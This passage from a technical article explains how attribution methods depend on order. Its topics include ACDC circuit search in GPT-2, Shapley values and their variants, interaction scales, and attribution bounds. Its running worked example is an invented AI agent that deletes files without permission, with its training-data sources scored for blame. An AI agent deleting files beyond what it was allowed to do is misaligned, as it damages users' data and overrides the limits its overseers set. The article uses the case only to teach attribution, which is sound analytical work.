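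Apart from the test on GPT-2, the evidence for the law comes from a single true-or-false task. The researchers chose the 81 parts because their weights promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about networks in general. Two intermediate doses can show that the response is smooth, but they can't rule out a gentle curve. The response also levels off at doses beyond −1, where the researchers don't claim that the law holds. Ordinary ablations can fall in that region, as in the example with a dose of −9.

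*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a test that helps compare the two accounts. The test reduced the output of GPT-2's primary heads by a quarter at a time and, after each reduction, measured the average loss from removing one backup head.

| Reduction in primary heads' output | Average loss from removing one backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

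The loss rises in almost equal steps, as the dose account predicts, with no sign of a threshold. The simplest reading is that the backups respond in proportion to how much is missing, although the averages could also look like this if each backup switched on all at once but at different points.

The same figures are also evidence against describing these backups as opponents of the correct answer. Removing one from the intact model lowers the margin by 0.047 on average, so they were already helping. A head is a counterweight if its slope is negative, even if its total contribution is positive throughout. The idea of released opposition fits the other 133 heads better, since together they lowered the margin until the researchers removed the primary heads.

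### What each account implies for credit

If the backups switch on when the primary heads are removed, the primary heads produced the answer in the intact model, and the loss of 0.28 understates their role because the backups took over. Researchers would credit the primary heads with the behaviour and separately list the backups, which matter mainly when the primary heads fail.

If the backup heads are counterweights, the intact model was already offsetting part of the primary heads' influence, and that offset disappears when the primary heads are removed. In that case, 0.28 is a fair measure of what the model loses without the primary heads. A description of the intact model should then include the backup heads too, sometimes with negative credit. Any figure for credit also needs a note of how the head was removed, because setting a head to zero and setting it to its average value can give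 different results.

Both accounts involve an interaction, which the slope γ measures in the dose account, so the primary heads still get 0.28 if removed first and 1.00 if removed last. The accounts differ about what the backups were doing before the removal. As in cases of preemption, removing whole groups can't show this. Partial reductions are more informative because, if the response is proportional, researchers can detect a counterweight by turning the primary heads down slightly.

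### How an automated search discards connections

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its parts, far too many to test by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a search method called ACDC that removes connections one after another:

1. Start with every connection in place, and list the network's parts from the output back to the input.
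2. Choose one connection into the first part. Replace the signal it carries with the signal from an altered prompt that doesn't call for the same answer.
3. Measure how much further this moves the model's output probabilities from those of the intact model.
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Test the next connection with all the earlier deletions still in place, then move on to the next part.

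On a task where GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The result can depend on order because each deletion changes the network that the next test starts from. Suppose a part B is active if it receives a signal from A1 or from A2 (an OR gate). ACDC tests the connection from A1 first. Replacing A1's signal changes nothing, because A2 keeps B active, so ACDC deletes the connection. It then tests the connection from A2. A1 is now disconnected, so replacing A2's signal turns B off, and ACDC keeps the connection. If ACDC had started with A2, it would have deleted that connection and kept the one from A1.

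The figures for GPT-2's name-movers show how this could affect a real circuit. Suppose the search applies the same rule to the two groups of heads and deletes a group if doing so reduces the answer margin by less than 0.5. If it tests the primary heads first, it deletes them, because the margin falls by only 0.28. Removing the backups would then reduce the margin by another 1.02, so it keeps them, and the final circuit leaves out the heads that contribute most to the answer. In the reverse order, the circuit contains only the primary heads. With a threshold of 0.2, the search would keep both groups in either order, so whether order matters depends on the threshold.

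If B needs signals from both A1 and A2 (an AND gate), ACDC gives the same result whichever connection it tests first. Replacing either signal turns B off, so ACDC restores the first connection before testing the second, and keeps both. In the earlier calculations with jointly necessary causes, the first cause removed got all the credit because the analyst left it out while testing the second.

Conmy and colleagues treat the order of testing as a setting the researcher chooses. They note that it affected the results in one of their experiments.

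### Adding signals instead of removing them

ACDC normally uses noising, which starts with every cause present and removes causes by running the model on the original prompt and replacing signals with those from an altered prompt. Denoising starts with every cause absent and adds them. The researcher runs the model on the altered prompt, inserts signals from the original one, and looks for those that change the output.

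In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out what each method finds for AND, OR and ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, each signal adds to the effect independently. The results below are for a step-by-step search, such as ACDC, with two connections.

| Type of gate | Connections found by noising | Connections found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND (both signals needed) | Both | Only the one tested last |
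| OR (either signal enough) | Only the one tested last | Both |
| ADDER (signals add up) | Both | Both |

Denoising misses part of an AND gate because inserting A1's original signal has no effect while A2's signal is still altered. The search marks A1 as irrelevant but leaves its original signal in place. Inserting A2's original signal then activates B, so A2 gets all the credit.

Some faster methods avoid this dependence on order by using gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once. But under noising they miss both connections in an OR gate, because removing either one has no effect while the other is present. Under denoising they miss both connections in an AND gate, because restoring either one has no effect while the other is absent.

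Chen, Yang and colleagues recommend using both noising and denoising. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER if both do. They checked the classification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections from each gate. In the AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. In the OR gates, removing one did little damage. In the ADDERs, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one.

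On the Mary-and-John task, the OR gates mostly joined heads that did the same job, while the AND gates joined heads with different jobs. This fits what researchers knew about the name-movers and their backups. Removing a circuit found with both methods also hurt performance more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that noising had missed alternative routes.

The classification depends on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDERs will look like AND gates just because denoising left them out. The researchers therefore kept the two circuits at about the same size. Real connections can also be partly redundant, as the name-movers are, and then the threshold partly determines which type of gate they appear to form.

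### The same search in a different order

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested how much ACDC's results depend on order. On the Mary-and-John task, they changed only the order of the attention heads within each layer, keeping the same threshold and still working from the last layer to the first. Heads within a layer work in parallel and their numbers are arbitrary, so there is no reason to prefer one order over another.

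| What replaces a deleted signal | Average connections per circuit | Connections in every circuit | Connections in at least one circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from an altered prompt | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the correct name to the other one. When signals from an altered prompt replaced those of the removed connections, about half of the connections in an average circuit appeared in the circuits from every order tried. When zeros replaced them, only about 14% did. These shares would fall if the researchers tried more orders, because each new circuit can only remove connections from the set common to all of them. Still, a researcher who ran ACDC once could not tell which connections were in that set.

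Changing the order did not seriously harm the quality of the circuits, so researchers can't use accuracy to decide which order to trust. OR gates would produce this pattern, but the test doesn't show that they caused all of the variation. A connection with an effect close to the threshold could also be kept in one order and removed in another.

### Two circuits that both score 100%

The same researchers also searched deliberately for circuits that differ. They used a method that learns which connections to keep, and added a penalty for reusing connections from circuits already found. Their standard was stricter than ACDC's, since each circuit had to work with every other connection set to zero.

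For the Mary-and-John task, the researchers found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both circuits chose the correct name every time. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%. The researchers describe this as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, about half as many. On other standard tasks, pairs of circuits had overlaps between 5% and 11% and accuracies above 91%.

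The penalty explains part of the difference. Without it, two searches from different random starting points produced circuits for the Mary-and-John task that overlapped by 18.5%. The low figures also measure overlap in connections, not in the parts they join. The two circuits with a 4.1% overlap shared 64% of their parts, though each used so much of the network that they would share more than 50% by chance.

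The overlap between circuits also depends on how closely they have to match the original model. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name. When they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%, so most of the connections in that pair still differed. There are probably many ways to prefer "Mary" to "John" but fewer ways to do everything else that GPT-2 does with the prompt.

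Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue mathematically that, with so many possible circuits, some very different ones must produce almost the same output. The proof requires more possible circuits than distinguishable patterns of output, but the number of those patterns grows exponentially with the number of test prompts. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof for tests with many prompts.

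The researchers also compared many circuits and found a chain of only three connections that by itself chose the correct name 86.7% of the time. The chain runs from the input to the first layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

| Connections removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
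| All three | 31.2% |

If a researcher removes the three connections one after another, the second one removed gets almost all the credit, whichever connection it is. The rest of the network can evidently make up for one missing connection but not for two. In a simple chain, the first removal would get all the credit, because breaking any link breaks the whole chain.

The small circuit may not do the task the way the full model does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* lists the same head as a negative name-mover, a type that lowers the logits of names. John appears twice in the prompt and Mary once, so a head that lowered the logit of every name in the prompt could produce the right answer by lowering John's more. If so, the circuit would pass the test without identifying the indirect object.

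The two circuits that scored 100% are still informative. Each can do the task on its own, and removing either one from the full model reduced its accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. But since this is true of both circuits, the evidence doesn't support calling either one *the* mechanism for the task.

The second circuit didn't keep working after the researchers removed the first, so the two aren't independent backups either. Removing the first also removes the 96 connections they share, which the second may need. The full model also has other connections, which the researchers set to zero when they tested each circuit alone, and these may push it towards the wrong name.

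Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that the different circuits are all active during normal operation. This is harder to establish because testing a circuit alone means setting about 96% of the network's connections to zero. A circuit that can do the task alone may contribute little in the intact model, just as Billy's rock could have broken the bottle but didn't.

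## Averaging over all orders: the Shapley value and its critics

When there is no reason to prefer one order over another, as with the attention heads within a layer, an analyst can calculate each cause's contribution in every possible order and take the average. This average is the cause's Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in *A value for n-person games* (1953) as a measure of what a player can expect from a game in which players gain by cooperating.

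With two causes, each cause's Shapley value is the average of its contributions when added first and when added last. In the first invented experiment, source A contributed 28 points when added first and 8 when added last, so its Shapley value is 18. Source B contributed 24 when added first and 4 when added last, so its value is 14. The two values add up to the true total of 32.

### Three causes, six orders

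Suppose an AI agent sometimes deletes files without permission, and its developer suspects three sources of training data. Sources A and B both contain examples of careless work, and source C teaches the model to use tools. The developer trains a model on each of the eight combinations and runs the same tests on all of them, with these invented results:

| Sources used | Tests in which the agent deletes files |
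|---|---|
| None, A only, B only, or A and B | 0% |
| C only | 6% |
| A and C | 36% |
| B and C | 30% |
| A, B and C | 42% |

C is necessary, because a model that can't use tools can't delete anything. A and B are largely redundant with each other. When C is present, A adds 30 points without B but only 12 with B.

| Order of adding | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 42 |
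| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9 | 6 | 27 |

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same causes come before cause i:

Shapley value of i = sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of causes, s is the number in S, and n! is the number of ways to order them all (3! = 6). The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i. For A, the terms are ⅓ × 0 (nothing before it), ⅙ × 0 (only B), ⅙ × 30 (only C) and ⅓ × 12 (both), which add up to 9.

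Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four axioms that only this method satisfies:

1. Efficiency: the credits add up to the total change.
2. Nullity: a cause that never changes the outcome gets no credit.
3. Symmetry: two causes that make the same difference in every combination get the same credit.
4. Linearity: if two outcomes are added together, each cause's credit for the sum is the sum of its credits for the two.

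Linearity is the least obvious of these. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called its additive part "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without linearity, an analyst could divide the total equally among all the causes that ever matter, which would give A, B and C 14 points each. The axiom is easy to defend in the file-deletion example because the rate is an average over many tests, and linearity ensures that a cause's credit for the average is the average of its credits in the individual tests.

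### Splitting the interactions equally

In 1959 the economist John Harsanyi showed that the same values can be reached without listing any orders. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, explains the method. Every group of causes has a "dividend", which is the part of its joint effect that the smaller groups within it don't account for. A single cause's dividend is its effect on its own, and a larger group's dividend is its interaction. In the example, four groups have a dividend other than zero:

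C: 6

A and C: 36 − 6 = 30

B and C: 30 − 6 = 24

A, B and C: 42 − 6 − 30 − 24 = −18

The three-way interaction is negative because A and B overlap once C is present. Splitting each dividend equally among the members of its group gives the Shapley values:

A = 30/2 − 18/3 = 9

B = 24/2 − 18/3 = 6

C = 6 + 30/2 + 24/2 − 18/3 = 27

The two methods agree because an interaction appears only when the last member of its group arrives, and in any single order that member gets all of it. Each member of a group of three arrives last in a third of the orders, so averaging over all orders gives each member a third of the interaction.

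With two causes, the Shapley value is therefore halfway between a cause's credit when added first and its credit when added last. This shortcut generally fails with three or more causes. For C, the halfway point between 6 and 42 is 24, which differs from the Shapley value because it includes half of the three-way interaction instead of a third.

Climate scientists used both methods before anyone in the field had shown that they were the same. According to Jansma, Lunt and colleagues proposed them as separate techniques in 2021, found that they agreed for up to four influences, and conjectured that they always would. Jansma proved the conjecture by recognising both as the Shapley value. In the simplified climate model with 14 influences, carbon dioxide gets 126.81 of the 141.30 degree-years of warming above the threshold, and methane gets 17.45. Together they exceed the total because the combined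 credit of the other 12 influences is negative.

### A convention on top of a measurement

Jansma's runs determine the interactions but not how to divide them, since any rule for dividing them, however odd, fits the runs equally well. In the file-deletion example, an analyst could give C all of both positive interactions and none of the negative one. C would then get 60 points, more than the total of 42, and A and B would share −18.

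Other rules are also sensible. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) study a version that splits each interaction in proportion to what the causes achieve on their own. For the two sources in the first experiment, this gives about 17.2 and 14.8 points instead of 18 and 14, and no further training run could show which pair is correct.

The best defence of the equal split is that it's fair when the analyst has no grounds for treating the causes differently. Dehez calls the Shapley value "more of a normative tool" than an answer to Shapley's original question about what a player may expect. Fairness matters when someone has to divide a fixed total, such as a bonus or a shared bill, but a developer who wants to know where a behaviour came from usually isn't doing that.

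The result also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the developer treats A and B as one source of careless examples. With only two causes, C gets the average of 6 and 42, which is 24. The merged source gets the average of 0 and 36, which is 18, although A and B got only 15 between them when listed separately. Kumar and colleagues show that the same thing happens when a model has two identical input variables. Two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could report different figures if only one counted the duplicate.

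They also give a biological example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A beetle grows long wings if it is kept at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. Asked why this beetle has longer wings than one without the change, people would rather cite the temperature, which was necessary, than a mutation that had a substitute. Kumar and colleagues think this preference conflicts with dividing the outcome into shares. The conflict is partly one of degree, since the Shapley value also favours the temperature, giving it ⅔ of the credit and each mutation ⅙. But the temperature's share would be ½ if biologists knew of only one such mutation, and ¾ if they knew of three.

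### Combinations nobody can run

Each added cause doubles the number of combinations, so with 20 causes there are more than a million models to fit. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small give about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

Analysts get around this by sampling orders at random, since each order gives one contribution for every cause. With 25 random orders, Jansma needed about 292 runs of the climate model instead of 16,384, and the largest error for any cause was typically 4.8 degree-years. That is good enough to identify carbon dioxide as the main cause but not to measure the small ones. Pairing each order with its reverse cut the typical largest error to 0.5 degree-years, with 50 orders and about 546 runs. Pairing helps when a cause that gets a lot of credit in one order gets little in the reverse, because the two errors then partly cancel.

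Sampling estimates the credits without recovering the individual interactions. It suits ablations, where each test takes little computation. It doesn't help much with pretraining, because even 292 full training runs of a large language model would be infeasible.

Some combinations can't be obtained, such as a useful model fine-tuned without pretraining. The Shapley value for those two stages averages two orders, and one of them starts with that model. In the earlier example with rates of 5% and 30%, assuming 0% for the missing model gives pretraining 17.5 points and fine-tuning 12.5. Both figures rest partly on that assumption, although they look like measurements.

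The same difficulty arises in machine learning, where researchers mostly use Shapley values to divide a single prediction among a model's inputs. To "remove" an input, they often replace its value with values from other cases. Frye and colleagues point out that in census data this can produce a person who has never married but is listed as a husband. The model's training data contain no such person, so its prediction is unreliable, but it still goes into the average. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on unrealistic ones, so that the explanations made the models look fair. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) likewise attributes some misleading Shapley values to sets of inputs that the calculation should not have included.

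Economists who compare two populations have to estimate most of the combinations. In *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) divided a US gender pay gap of $7.91 an hour among three differences: in education, in occupation for a given education, and in pay for a given education and occupation. Of the eight possible combinations, only two appear in the data, the one with all three as they are for men and the one with all three as they are for women. The researchers estimated the other six with statistical models. Following a single causal path from education to occupation to pay would have required only two estimates. They recommend choosing between the methods according to whether each difference has much the same effect regardless of the others. If it does, the single path gives nearly the same answer with much less work.

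### Credit for a variable that does nothing

Analysts can fill in the missing inputs with values that fit the known ones, which avoids impossible combinations such as a husband who has never married. But an input that the model ignores can then get credit because it carries information about another input.

In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging each variable's sequential sum of squares over all orders of entry. Cho and Joseph (2026) note in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that the results correspond to Shapley values. Suppose y equals x1, and x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1 but no effect on y. Then x2 explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance if it enters first and nothing if it enters second. Its average is 40.5%, even though changing x2 would not change y.

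The Shapley share changes little if the variable has a tiny real effect instead of none. In another of Cho and Joseph's examples, y = x1 + x2 + 0.001x3, and x3 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The Shapley method gives x3 about 20% of the credit. Proportional marginal effects, a measure Herin and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives it 0.00005%.

The newer measure still averages over orders but gives them unequal weights, based on how much explained variance would be lost without each group of variables. In the example with y = x1, leaving out x2 loses no explained variance, so all the weight goes to the order in which x2 enters last. Cho and Joseph extended the measure to noisy data by first screening out variables that seem to have no effect.

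Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, in which lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. If a model uses neighbourhood but never receives race directly, an auditor may still want race to get credit for the model's decisions because the two are correlated. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if one input changed would want race to get no credit.

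### What the average doesn't predict

In the file-deletion example, dropping C from the full mixture would lower the rate by 42 points, although C's credit is only 27. Dropping A would lower it by 12, compared with a credit of 9. Dropping B would lower it by 6, which matches its credit only by coincidence. Dropping A and B together would lower it by 36, although their credits add up to 15. A developer who has trained all eight models can read these drops from the table of rates.

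An input can get a positive credit even when raising it would lower the score. Kumar and colleagues describe a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around an average of 0 and the average score is also 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the input gets a credit of +2. That person might well conclude that a higher x would help, but 2 is the maximum, so any change in x would lower their score.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers any method, including the Shapley-based SHAP, whose credits add up to the total and which, when the inputs don't interact, credits each one as if it were considered alone. For models as flexible as an ordinary neural network, someone who sees only the credits can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise the output,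 or whether the output depends on that input at all near its current value.

A cause that raises an outcome by 10 points in one order and lowers it by 10 in the other has a Shapley value of zero, even though it changes the outcome in both. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

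The theorem describes the worst case over models consistent with the same credits, so it doesn't show that every such inference is wrong. For a linear model, most methods give the right answer. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets, and they sensibly recommend deciding which change is of interest, then running the model many times with that change. For training data, this means retraining without the suspected source, which requires one new model instead of one for each combination.

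### Choosing which orders count

Frye and colleagues accept most of Shapley's framework but reject symmetry. They argue that if one variable causes another and the two carry identical information, an analyst might reasonably want to credit only the cause. Their asymmetric Shapley values are still averages over orders, but the analyst decides how much weight each order gets. The credits still add up to the total, and a cause that adds nothing in any order gets no credit.

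They suggest two ways to use causal knowledge. The "distal" approach uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects, which favours root causes. The "proximate" approach uses only the reverse orders, which favours immediate causes.

They tried the distal approach on a neural network that used 12 census variables to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight variables, such as education and marital status. Only one in 495 of the possible orders meets this requirement. For the same network and data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and the asymmetric value gives it the credit for what it reveals about them.

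The effect of restricting the orders is easy to see with only two causes. Suppose the developer in the first invented experiment trained on A in one stage and B in the next, and the four rates stayed the same.

| Orders admitted | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with equal weight | 18 | 14 |
| Only A then B, as in training | 28 | 4 |
| Only B then A | 8 | 24 |

Counting only the historical order gives the same answer as testing the model after each stage. It also removes the need for a model trained on B alone, which is used only in the order that starts with B. This helps when nobody can train that model, but the answer then contains no information about what B would have done without A.

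More generally, if the analyst gives a weight of w to the order that starts with A, A's credit is 8 + 20w, which can be anything from 8 to 28. The analyst has to justify w just as someone using a single order has to justify that order. Knowing the causal order isn't enough to determine w, since the distal and proximate approaches give opposite answers from the same causal order. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for these calculations, notes that asymmetric Shapley values and a related "causal" version both rely on the user to specify a causal ordering.

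*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines strict rules about which causes must come first with adjustable weights for the rest. A cause with a larger weight tends to come later. If the developer sets no strict rule and gives B three times A's weight, B comes last three-quarters of the time, so A gets 23 points and B gets 9. If a strict rule puts A first, the weights make no difference.

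The method was designed partly for markets in training data, where some sellers may have copied their data from others. An ordinary Shapley value rewards copying, because in many orders the copy comes before the original and looks just as useful. In a test with images of handwritten digits, requiring originals to come before copies turned the copier's credit negative. The strict rule is well justified here because the copy could not have existed without the original. The case for putting A first in the two-stage example is weaker, because the developer could have trained on B without using A.

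Lee and colleagues describe the ordering rules as an input to the model rather than an observed fact, and recommend changing one rule at a time to see which ones matter. They tested this on the census variables, using a more detailed set of rules that an AI system had helped suggest. Most single changes shifted the credits by less than 5% overall, but a few shifted them noticeably more. The two-stage example has only two causes and therefore one rule, and dropping that rule moves 10 of the 32 points from A to B.

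## When order misleads a claim about origins, and how to report it

Developers usually want these credits so that they can say where a behaviour came from. Such claims often rest on a single test, in which researchers remove a suspected cause, X, and the behaviour weakens. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The behaviour weakens when X is absent and everything else is in state R.
2. R is the state that matters for the question.
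3. Other reasonable states would give a similar answer.
4. So X is the main source of the behaviour.

The test is evidence only that the behaviour weakened in one state. Each further step in the argument could be wrong and needs separate support.

### How the argument can fail

The weakening may be due to chance. Suppose the developer in the A and B experiment ran 200 tests on each model. Removing A lowered the rate from 34% to 26%, but the margin of error on that 8-point drop would be about 9 points, even before allowing for differences between training runs. An ablation can also remove more than X, as when deleting blocks of layers also deleted the normalization layers inside them.

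R may be the wrong state for the question. In *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025) discuss a trial of aspirin and EPA, an omega-3 fatty acid, for preventing bowel growths. Participants took one, both or neither. They say the aim was to find out what EPA does without aspirin, but the main analysis compared everyone who took EPA with everyone who didn't, and both groups included people on aspirin. That comparison answers the question only if aspirin doesn't change the effect of EPA.

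The same analysis of the A and B experiment would give A an effect of 18 points, which is also its Shapley value. But adding A never changes the rate by 18 points. Kahan and colleagues point out that such an average doesn't usually match how doctors use treatments.

If the question is how a behaviour arose, the finished network may be the wrong reference state, because a network trained without X might have learned the behaviour another way.

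The answer may also be very different if the test starts from another reasonable state. Switching off GPT-2's primary name-mover heads lowered the answer margin by 0.28 with the backup heads present and by 1.00 without them. A researcher who tested only the intact network would not learn of the larger effect.

X can make the same difference in every state without being the *main* source. A data source that always adds 5 points to the rate satisfies all three premises, even if another adds 40. To call X the main source, researchers also have to measure the other causes the same way.

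### Matching the measure to the question

Many of these mistakes come from treating the answer to one question as the answer to another. The last column shows each measure applied to source A.

| Question | Measure | Answer for A |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if we remove X now? | Removed first: compare the full system with the same system minus X | The rate falls by 8 points |
| Is X enough on its own? | Added first: add X to a system with none of the other causes | Largely: it raises the rate by 28 of the 32 points |
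| Would the behaviour have arisen without X in training? | Retraining: leave out X and keep the rest of the training the same | Yes, in 26% of tests |
| How should we divide the total? | An averaging rule, named as a convention | 18 points if both orders count equally |

For a data source, removal and retraining are the same experiment, but for a part of a network they aren't.

Anthropic's 19-fold figure for its rewriting step answers the question about removal, not the one about dividing the total.

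Sometimes the question determines the order. In *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, Saarela and Karvanen (2026) consider how much of the variation in hospital care is associated with patients' social group, their medical condition and the hospital they attend. If social group enters first, it gets credit for everything it leads to, including differences in patients' medical condition. If medical condition enters first, social group gets credit only for differences in care between patients with the same condition. Someone investigating unfair treatment may well want medical condition entered first, while someone studying the overall effects of social disadvantage would want social group entered first.

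Saarela and Karvanen therefore treat the order as part of the question and don't average over orders. They prefer to credit causes as a group when the causes act in parallel and have a similar role. In the A and B experiment, the group's credit is 32 points in either order.

### The same data on three scales

A question about order must also specify a scale. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of tests with neither of two causes, 10% with either one alone and 55% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is 55 − 10 − 10 + 1 = +36, so each cause gets more credit if it comes last (45 points) than if it comes first (9 points).

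| Scale | Effect of a cause added first | Effect of a cause added last |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +9 | +45 |
| Multiples of the rate | ×10 | ×5.5 |
| Multiples of the odds | ×11 | ×11 |

The odds are the number of tests with the behaviour divided by the number without it, which gives 1/99, 10/90 and 55/45. Each cause multiplies the odds by 11, whether it comes first or last. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each cause adds about 2.4 to the log-odds, and the interaction is exactly zero.

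This pattern could easily arise in a language model. When a model chooses between two options, the difference between their logits is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. Two causes that each add 2.4 to this difference don't interact in logits, but in a table of percentages they seem to reinforce each other strongly. A researcher who measures logits and another who counts bad answers could disagree about the interaction without either making a mistake.

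VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, note that if two causes both affect an outcome, they must interact when their effects are measured in percentage points, in multiples of the risk, or both. So reporting that two causes "interact" adds almost nothing to the fact that both have an effect, unless the report names the scale.

Percentage points are usually the better choice for decisions. In one of VanderWeele and Knol's examples, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in people without a certain gene variant and from 4% to 9% in people with it. The drug multiplies the cure rate by more in people without the variant (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure five extra people if given to those with the variant and only three if given to those without it. The EQUATOR Network's *Statistical methods* guidance reports a consensus that absolute risks are more appropriate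 for decisions in medicine and public health. Much the same reasoning applies to a developer who wants fewer bad answers.

Changing the scale can remove some interactions, but Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, warn against doing this with a scale that nobody can interpret. Changing the scale also can't remove an interaction in which the effect reverses direction between groups. In a study they cite, among women of normal weight, those who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer than those who never had, while among obese women, those who had used it had a 33% lower risk. A single overall figure for the therapy would hide this reversal on any scale.

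### Reporting the whole range

Even after the scale is settled, dividing the total among the causes requires a rule. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, proposes reporting every answer that a defensible rule could give. In this framework, a valid decomposition credits each cause with its full individual effect, plus anywhere from none to all of each effect it produces jointly with other causes. The lowest and highest credits a cause can get are its attribution bounds.

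In the A and B experiment, the two orders already give the extremes, so A's credit ranges from 8 to 28 points and B's from 4 to 24. The two credits must add up to 32, so they can't both be at the top of their ranges.

Weitze proves that these are the only decompositions that meet four conditions, including that a cause with no effect gets no credit. That condition excludes "last-touch" attribution, a common method in advertising that gives all the credit to the last ad a customer saw, even if only an earlier ad influenced the customer. Crediting fine-tuning with a behaviour just because it was the last stage of training would be the same mistake.

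The framework also covers cases in which one cause affects the other. Weitze reanalysed an experiment in which 265 people read a news story about either Latino or European immigrants. The causes were the story's framing and the reader's anxiety, and the outcome was negative feeling towards immigrants. Some of the framing's effect came through anxiety, so that part could be credited to either cause.

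He also reanalysed an experiment in Jamaica that gave toddlers with stunted growth a nutritional supplement, psychosocial stimulation, both or neither. Researchers measured the children's earnings decades later.

| Cause | Lowest credit | Highest credit | Effect of both causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of the story | 0.037 | 0.156 | 0.451 standard deviations |
| Reader's anxiety | 0.295 | 0.413 | 0.451 standard deviations |
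| Stimulation | 0.172 | 0.178 | 0.119 in log earnings |
| Supplement | −0.060 | −0.053 | 0.119 in log earnings |

Researchers who reported only one figure from the immigration study could play down or emphasise the role of the media by choosing the rule that produced it. The framing effect isn't statistically distinguishable from zero at 0.037, but it is at 0.156.

However, the full range may be wider than it needs to be. Judging by the separate effects Weitze reports, removing the causes one at a time would credit framing with between about 0.04 and 0.11, whatever the order. Framing reaches 0.156 only if it is credited with all of the positive effect that came through anxiety and none of the negative interactions, and no order of removal divides the credit that way.

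Weitze's paper covers two causes, and extending the same rule to three makes the problem worse. In the file-deletion example, the credit for the tool-use data (C) ranges from 6 to 42 points over the six orders, but from −12 to 60 if the rule allows any split of each interaction. With three or more causes, the range over the possible orders is probably more useful.

### When the order does no harm

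The Jamaican results are the simplest case in which order does not mislead. The effects are nearly additive, so every rule for dividing the credit gives almost the same answer.

But the estimated interaction can be small by chance. The follow-up included only 105 people, too few to rule out a much larger interaction, so the narrow ranges make the result look more certain than it is. Kahan and colleagues warn that trials designed to test two treatments efficiently can usually detect only very large interactions.

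Berrington de González and Cox describe a study with a similar problem. Smoking alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. If the two effects had simply added together, the joint figure would have been 30.9. The difference between 43.1 and 30.9 wasn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the joint figure ran from 20.1 to 88.6, so the data fit both no interaction and a very large one.

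Order also matters little when the question is only which cause contributed more and the causes' ranges of credit don't overlap. Anxiety's lowest credit in the immigration study is nearly twice framing's highest, so anxiety gets more credit under every valid rule. That ranking is still less certain than the table suggests, because nobody randomly assigned the readers' anxiety and the confidence intervals around those two figures overlap slightly.

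Finally, the question may settle the order, as it does for a developer deciding whether to drop A from the current mixture.

### Are wide ranges any use?

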